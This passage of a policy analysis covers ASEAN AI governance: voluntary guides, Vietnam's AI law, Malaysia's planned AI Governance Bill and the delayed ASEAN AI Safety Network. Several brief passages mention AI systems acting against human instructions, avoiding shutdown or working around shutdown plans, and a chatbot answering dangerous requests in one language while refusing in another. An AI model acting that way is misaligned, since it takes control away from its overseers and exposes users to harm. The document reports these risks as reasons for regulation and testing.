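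The roadmap contains some of the best evidence for the critics. According to the roadmap, responsible AI initiatives in the region "tend to falter" because agencies have unclear mandates and duplicate or contradict each other's work. Governments also tend to give these initiatives lower priority than profitable projects that attract investors. A voluntary guide does little to change those priorities, because the companies with the most to gain from cutting corners can ignore it.

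Guidance can still have force if someone checks whether companies follow it. Kashyap (2026), in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*, gives the example of Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore. In 2024, the regulator reviewed how selected banks managed AI and published good practices for the whole industry. It cannot fine a bank for departing from them, but it can inspect the bank's records, consider the departure when assessing the bank's risks, and scrutinize the bank more closely. A Singaporean bank that uses AI for loans therefore has good reason to test the system itself rather than trust the supplier.

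ASEAN has no such inspector. Its guides can give national regulators a common starting point, but their effect on a loan applicant depends mostly on what those regulators do with them.

### Vietnam's law

Vietnam's AI law, the first comprehensive one in Southeast Asia, took effect on 1 March 2026. It sorts systems by the harm they could do and sets stricter requirements for riskier ones. Laws of this type require documentation, testing, monitoring and human oversight. ASEAN recommends much the same practices, but in Vietnam they are legal duties.

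The law also applies to foreign providers. A company that supplies a high-risk system must have a contact point in Vietnam and, if the system needs certification, a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. Kashyap points out that a foreign supplier may still be hard to reach, but the regulator can hold the local bank or hospital responsible for checking the systems it uses.

Two days before the law took effect, an industry association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked for an 18-month moratorium. The law took effect on schedule, but systems already in use have until about March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. It is too early to know whether the law protects people better than guidance does, because an existing system for deciding loans, for example, may not have to comply for another nine months.

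### Malaysia's AI Governance Bill

Malaysia is also moving towards binding rules but does not have them yet. On 5 October 2026, Gobind told Parliament that the government would table the AI Governance Bill early in 2027. He described it as a framework for all sectors that would complement existing industry-specific laws.

On 28 October he told Parliament that the bill was still being drafted and explained the risks it was meant to address. One was autonomous AI, including systems that act against human instructions or avoid being switched off, behaviour he said the American AI company Anthropic had reported. According to Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti* (2026), he also said the bill would focus on impersonation and on false information that is hard to detect and hard to hold anyone accountable for. The government is preparing an AI code of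 ethics and a standards platform to support the law.

ASEAN had already listed impersonation and false information among its six generative AI risks. The 2024 guide recommends that companies consider how staff could take control of a safety-critical system or shut it down safely, but such a plan may fail if the system works around it. Malaysia cannot control how foreign companies train their models, but it could require companies operating in Malaysia to test for this behaviour and limit what their systems can do without approval. Gobind has not said whether the bill will include these requirements.

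On 24 November, he said the bill would create a national system for reporting AI incidents, so that the government could spot patterns and improve safeguards, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). Malaysia is also working on crisis protocols and mandatory responses for high-risk uses, such as chatbots on which children could become emotionally dependent. The reporting system would go further than the Expanded Guide, which suggested that ASEAN agree on what an AI incident is. It is unclear who would have to report incidents and what the penalties would be.

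### Anwar's argument in Manila

At the time of the ASEAN summit in Manila in November 2026, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that global technology corporations must not be allowed to dictate how AI develops or how countries govern it. He also said ASEAN members must maintain their data independence, according to The Star's *Stronger AI safeguards needed* (2026).

His argument makes the dispute over voluntary rules partly about power. When companies classify their own risks and choose their own safeguards, they have a large say in how strict the rules are in practice. A binding law would move some of that power to governments. It would not require governments to shut out foreign companies, and Gobind doesn't seem to want them to. In October he called for a "pragmatic" approach to data sovereignty, with controls proportionate to the risk, and said Malaysia would stay open to cross-border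 trade and cooperation.

National laws could also work against the consistent standards that Gobind called for in Bangkok. If Malaysia and Vietnam define high-risk AI differently, Google or Microsoft could afford to comply twice far more easily than a start-up in Kuala Lumpur could. Badly coordinated laws might therefore strengthen the companies that Anwar wants to restrain. ASEAN's voluntary guides could help prevent this if governments use the same definitions and tests when they write their laws.

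## What is the ASEAN AI Safety Network, and has it been set up?

The ASEAN AI Safety Network, or ASEAN AI Safe, is a planned body through which Southeast Asian governments would share knowledge about AI risks, train officials and coordinate research. Malaysia proposed it, and ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration on it in October 2025. It would have no power over companies or governments, and its announced functions do not include testing the most advanced AI models.

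The network had probably not started work by early December 2026. Gobind had said its headquarters would open in Kuala Lumpur early that year, but in July ASEAN's Secretary-General still described its formal establishment as a future event. A limited search found no report of a launch after July.

### From Bangkok to the leaders' declaration

After the digital ministers endorsed the project in Bangkok in January 2025, Gobind's ministry had the Malaysia Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (MYCentre4IR) study whether it was feasible and consult the other member states. MYCentre4IR is a policy centre in the World Economic Forum's network and part of MyDIGITAL Corporation, an agency under the ministry. The ministry's announcement, *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (MyDIGITAL, 2025), calls the study "extensive" but gives no findings or cost estimates.

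The network's aim was partly diplomatic. Adrian Marcellus, who heads both MyDIGITAL Corporation and the centre, wanted member states to combine their strengths and gain a "better voice on the global stage", according to Gonzalez in *The ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety for the region*. Few ASEAN governments have much influence over AI companies or international rules alone, so this is a sensible reason to have a network even if it never does any technical work.

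The Philippines, the next ASEAN chair, supported the idea. In remarks published by its Presidential Communications Office, apparently about the May 2025 summit, the Philippine president said ASEAN was still developing the declaration and called it a crucial step.

Kao Kim Hourn, ASEAN's Secretary-General, promoted the network at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 26 July as a way to build trust, transparency and accountability into AI development (Kasan Anuar, *ASEAN To Establish AI Safety Initiative*, 2025). On 12 August, he told the ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit in Kuala Lumpur that ASEAN was drafting the declaration under Malaysia's leadership (Kao, *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, 2025). ASEAN's leaders were due to endorse it in October, with a first rollout by early 2026 (The Sun, *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit*,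 2025).

The leaders kept to the first of those dates and adopted the declaration in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October. This came nine months after the Bangkok endorsement, while DEFA took more than three years from first talks to signature. The declaration was easier to agree on because it required no government to change its laws and postponed decisions about money.

### What the leaders agreed to

The declaration opens with the members' shared interest in gaining the benefits of AI "while mitigating its associated risks", as ASEAN (2025) published it. CADE, a project that follows digital policy on behalf of civil society groups, has summarised the rest. According to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, the network's functions include:

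- sharing knowledge and good practice
- coordinating research
- encouraging cooperation between different fields of expertise
- helping to develop national and regional safeguards

The network is voluntary and non-binding. It respects national sovereignty but encourages governments to align their policies with regional principles and international standards. It is meant to support two existing bodies, ADGSOM and WG-AI, not replace them.

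The risks covered by the declaration include fraud, misinformation, harms that cross borders and the uneven technical capacity of member states. If criminals in one ASEAN country cloned a company director's voice and persuaded an accountant in Penang to transfer money to a bank account in Bangkok, Malaysian officials could use the network to tell their counterparts how the fraud worked. Universities in several countries could work together on detecting cloned voices in Malay, Thai and Khmer. The network could then train officials in countries that have not yet seen this kind of fraud, and help governments draft advice for banks.

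The network could not freeze the account, make the company behind the voice-cloning tool hand over its records, or force a government to report the case. Police, courts and regulators would still have to do that under national law. The network would be most useful for preventing further frauds, if officials in other countries acted on the warning.

Because the network is voluntary, a government with no AI law and few specialists can join without taking on duties it cannot meet, but members can also contribute very little. Countries may be especially reluctant to share information about failures in their own public services, which is some of the information their neighbours would most need.

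The declaration also gives the network much of the work that WG-AI already does. According to the Vietnamese outlet VJST, WG-AI trains officials and is ASEAN's main contact on AI for outside partners. One sensible division would be for WG-AI to write policy and for the network's full-time staff to organise research and training. The ministers' Hanoi declaration suggests a similar division, but it assigns the practical work to WG-AI and "supporting mechanisms" together, without dividing it between them. In ASEAN's published text, this work includes sharing good practice on AI infrastructure, exploring uses of AI and setting up sandboxes, which are controlled settings for testing new systems. The roadmap's warning about unclear mandates is a good reason to settle the division of labour early.

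### Who would run it, and who would pay?

Malaysia wants to host a permanent secretariat in Kuala Lumpur. Gobind said it would coordinate the network's programmes and activities (Engku Ab Latif, *ASEAN AI Safety Network Regional HQ To Be Established In Kuala Lumpur*, 2025). A Governing Council of ASEAN senior officials would provide strategic direction (US-ASEAN Business Council, *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026*, 2025). Malaysia would therefore run the secretariat but not control the agenda alone.

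The role of people outside government is less certain. CADE considers civil society an "integral component" of the network because the declaration lists it as a partner, alongside academia and industry. But partners do not necessarily have a vote, and the council described by the Business Council would consist only of officials. Unless the secretariat pays for small civil society groups to take part, industry is likely to have more influence in practice, because a small consumer group in Vientiane probably can't afford to send staff to every workshop as companies can.

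The leaders left ministers to work out the operating rules and a "sustainable funding model". Malaysia was to prepare a formal proposal and bring it to the digital ministers for endorsement.

There are several ways to fund the network, each with drawbacks. ASEAN members pay equal shares of the ASEAN Secretariat's operating budget, but equal shares for an AI body would be a greater burden for Laos or Timor-Leste than for Singapore. Malaysia could pay for most of it as host, which would be quick but leave the network dependent on one country's budget. Outside governments and companies could also contribute. In Hanoi, the digital ministers encouraged ASEAN's partners to finance digital work in general. But outside funding can be unreliable. USAID, which funded ASEAN's Responsible AI Roadmap, largely shut down in 2025. Money from AI companies would create a conflict of interest if the network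 advised on regulating them.

ASEAN already has regional centres that could serve as models. In the chair's statement from their May 2026 meeting, ASEAN leaders thanked member states, partner governments and international organisations for contributing to the work of the ASEAN Regional Mine Action Centre in Phnom Penh, which helps countries deal with unexploded weapons. They also praised the ASEAN Narcotics Cooperation Center for its annual report on drugs (ASEAN, 2026). A yearly report on AI fraud and other incidents would be similarly modest, and governments could use it without giving the network new powers.

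### How does it differ from an AI safety institute?

*As AI use implodes, concerns arise over states' ability to mitigate risks*, published in February 2025 by the Kuala Lumpur think tank ISIS Malaysia, defines an AI safety institute as a state-backed body that evaluates the most advanced AI models and tries to ensure they are safe.

To test a model, an institute needs access to it, ideally before its public release. The institute's specialists might check whether the model can help someone break into a computer system or make a weapon. They then try to get around the safeguards meant to prevent this, and report any weaknesses to the developer or the government. This work requires scarce technical staff, a lot of computing power and the cooperation of companies that are mostly American or Chinese.

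| | AI safety institute that tests models | ASEAN AI Safe, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Who oversees it | Usually one government | Senior officials from ASEAN members |
| Main work | Evaluating advanced models | Sharing knowledge, training and coordinating research |
| What it needs most | Specialists, computing power and access to models | Staff, funding and governments willing to share information |
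| What it produces | Findings about particular models | Advice, training and common approaches |

ISIS Malaysia, a think tank, described the EU's AI office as focused on regulatory oversight, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute as focused more on innovation, practical use and commercial development. It expected any further institutes in ASEAN to reflect each country's ambitions and resources.

It also argued that a regional network could be more practical than a separate institute in every country. Many member states lack the research facilities, expertise and rules needed to audit a company's private algorithm, for example. They may also struggle to recognise harms from technology that few of their people have used. A network would let them share the expertise the region already has.

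This is a good argument for cooperation, but a network can only share expertise that some of its members have. If only one or two governments can test models, the others will depend on them for results, and a secretariat in Kuala Lumpur will not change that by itself. The network would probably work best if countries with testing skills helped those without, at least until more members develop their own.

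### What does "safety" mean here?

Gobind has mostly used "safety" broadly. In January 2026 he described the network as a platform for cooperation on "capacity building, regulatory preparedness and safeguard measures", so that innovation could continue while governments dealt with risks and misuse (The Star, *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL*, 2026). Capacity building means training people and improving institutions. Most of these activities concern how governments and companies use AI, rather than what happens inside a model.

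After the leaders adopted the declaration, Gobind also said each country needed to understand the structures the others were building so they could develop AI safety policies together. This understanding is useful in a region with different laws and languages. For example, an official in Jakarta who wanted to regulate medical chatbots could learn from a counterpart in Hanoi who had already tried.

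Kao (2026) used more ambitious language in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, given in Shanghai in July 2026, linking the network to a "shared consensus" that AI must not surpass or replace humans. The network's announced functions would not let it prevent either outcome. It could not stop a company from training a more capable model, or find out whether an existing one would resist being shut down. Gobind now gives the risk of AI resisting shutdown as a reason for Malaysia's AI Governance Bill, and a national law has a better chance of addressing that risk than a voluntary network does.

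The network could still move towards technical testing later, because coordinating research is one of its functions. It could begin with regional benchmarks for AI systems that work in Southeast Asian languages, which ASEAN's Expanded Guide already suggests. This would be a smaller job than testing every risk from advanced AI, and it could catch problems that foreign testers may never check for, such as a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Burmese.

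### How far did ASEAN follow ISIS Malaysia's advice?

ISIS Malaysia recommended building the network in three phases. ASEAN would first define the network's scope, including common definitions, guidelines, risk assessment and ethics. It would then train people and run pilot projects to keep the gap between richer and poorer members from widening. It would wait until the last phase to consolidate a lasting network of governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

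ASEAN adopted much of the content but not the order, as its leaders announced the network before the ministers had agreed how it would work. In ASEAN's defence, the two AI guides and the roadmap had already covered some of the first phase, and officials often find it easier to get a budget for something that leaders have endorsed. The risk is that people will treat the declaration as the achievement. In October 2025, CADE ran a headline that ASEAN "launches" the network, although Malaysia, in its own announcement that month, still described what the network would do "once formally operational".

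The think tank also said it was unclear how Malaysia's new National AI Office would steer regional cooperation, and that the office first had to develop its expertise and domestic rules to be a credible leader. The ministry ended up using MYCentre4IR for the feasibility study and consultations. Malaysia was still drafting its AI law a year after the leaders adopted the declaration. It could still host a secretariat, but it will have less experience of its own to offer than Vietnam, which already has a law to enforce.

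ISIS Malaysia's research proposals seem more specific than the declaration's. They included tools for detecting bias, AI applications for particular fields and ways to make algorithms more transparent. ISIS Malaysia also wanted rules on intellectual property and data sharing, which CADE's summary of the declaration does not mention. Without such rules, a hospital in Manila may be unable to share patient data that researchers in Singapore need to test a diagnostic system, even if both governments support the project.

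The think tank cited the ASEAN Intergovernmental Commission on Human Rights as a precedent for involving people outside government, and said it had achieved some success. The commission is not a very encouraging model, because governments appoint its members and it cannot compel a state to do anything. In May 2026, more than sixteen years after the commission began work, ASEAN's leaders still referred to the need to strengthen its institutional capacity.

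### Has it opened?

Gobind gave the clearest deadline on 28 October 2025, two days after the leaders adopted the declaration, when he said the regional headquarters would open in Kuala Lumpur in early 2026. He also said that ASEAN needed to explore how to "advance discussions toward establishing a network", which suggests that much was still undecided.

In December, the US-ASEAN Business Council expected Malaysia to present the formal proposal to the digital ministers in Hanoi in mid-January. It expected the headquarters to follow once the ministers had endorsed the proposal.

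It is not clear whether the ministers approved an operating or funding plan. Gobind's statement after the meeting covered the leaders' declaration and confirmed Kuala Lumpur as the secretariat's home. He did not mention a plan, and the Hanoi declaration does not contain one. The ministers may have approved one without announcing it, or they may have sent it back to officials for more work.

Other speakers in Hanoi seemed to expect a slower start. Vietnam's Prime Minister, Pham Minh Chinh, called for the "gradually effective operation" of the network, according to CAND's *Vietnam pledges continued active, responsible role in ASEAN digital cooperation*. Kao suggested that ASEAN and Japan use the network to cooperate on safe and reliable AI, but ASEAN reported only that it would be established "this year". The deadline had already moved from early 2026 to any time in 2026.

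| Date | Speaker or source | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | The Sun | First rollout by early 2026 |
| October 2025 | Gobind | Headquarters open early in 2026 |
| December 2025 | US-ASEAN Business Council | Headquarters open early in 2026, after ministers endorse the plan |
| January 2026 | Kao | Established during 2026 |
| July 2026 | Kao | Formally established during 2026 |

Kao's speech of 18 July 2026, given after Gobind's deadline had passed, is the latest clear statement of the network's status. He called the network the world's first regionally endorsed AI safety network and said it "will be formally established within this year".

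A limited search found no announcement of an opening, a director, staff, a budget or a work programme by early December. A small office could have opened without much publicity, and the leaders' summit in Manila in November was a natural occasion to establish the network formally. But Malaysia had promoted the project heavily for almost two years, so Gobind's ministry would probably have publicised the opening of the headquarters.

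In Manila in November, Malaysia called for closer cooperation between ASEAN and China on AI governance and safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). Kao had similarly proposed in July that the two sides coordinate on standards, training and safety norms. A working secretariat would give China, Japan and other partners one office to deal with on such projects. Until it exists, they can continue to go through WG-AI.
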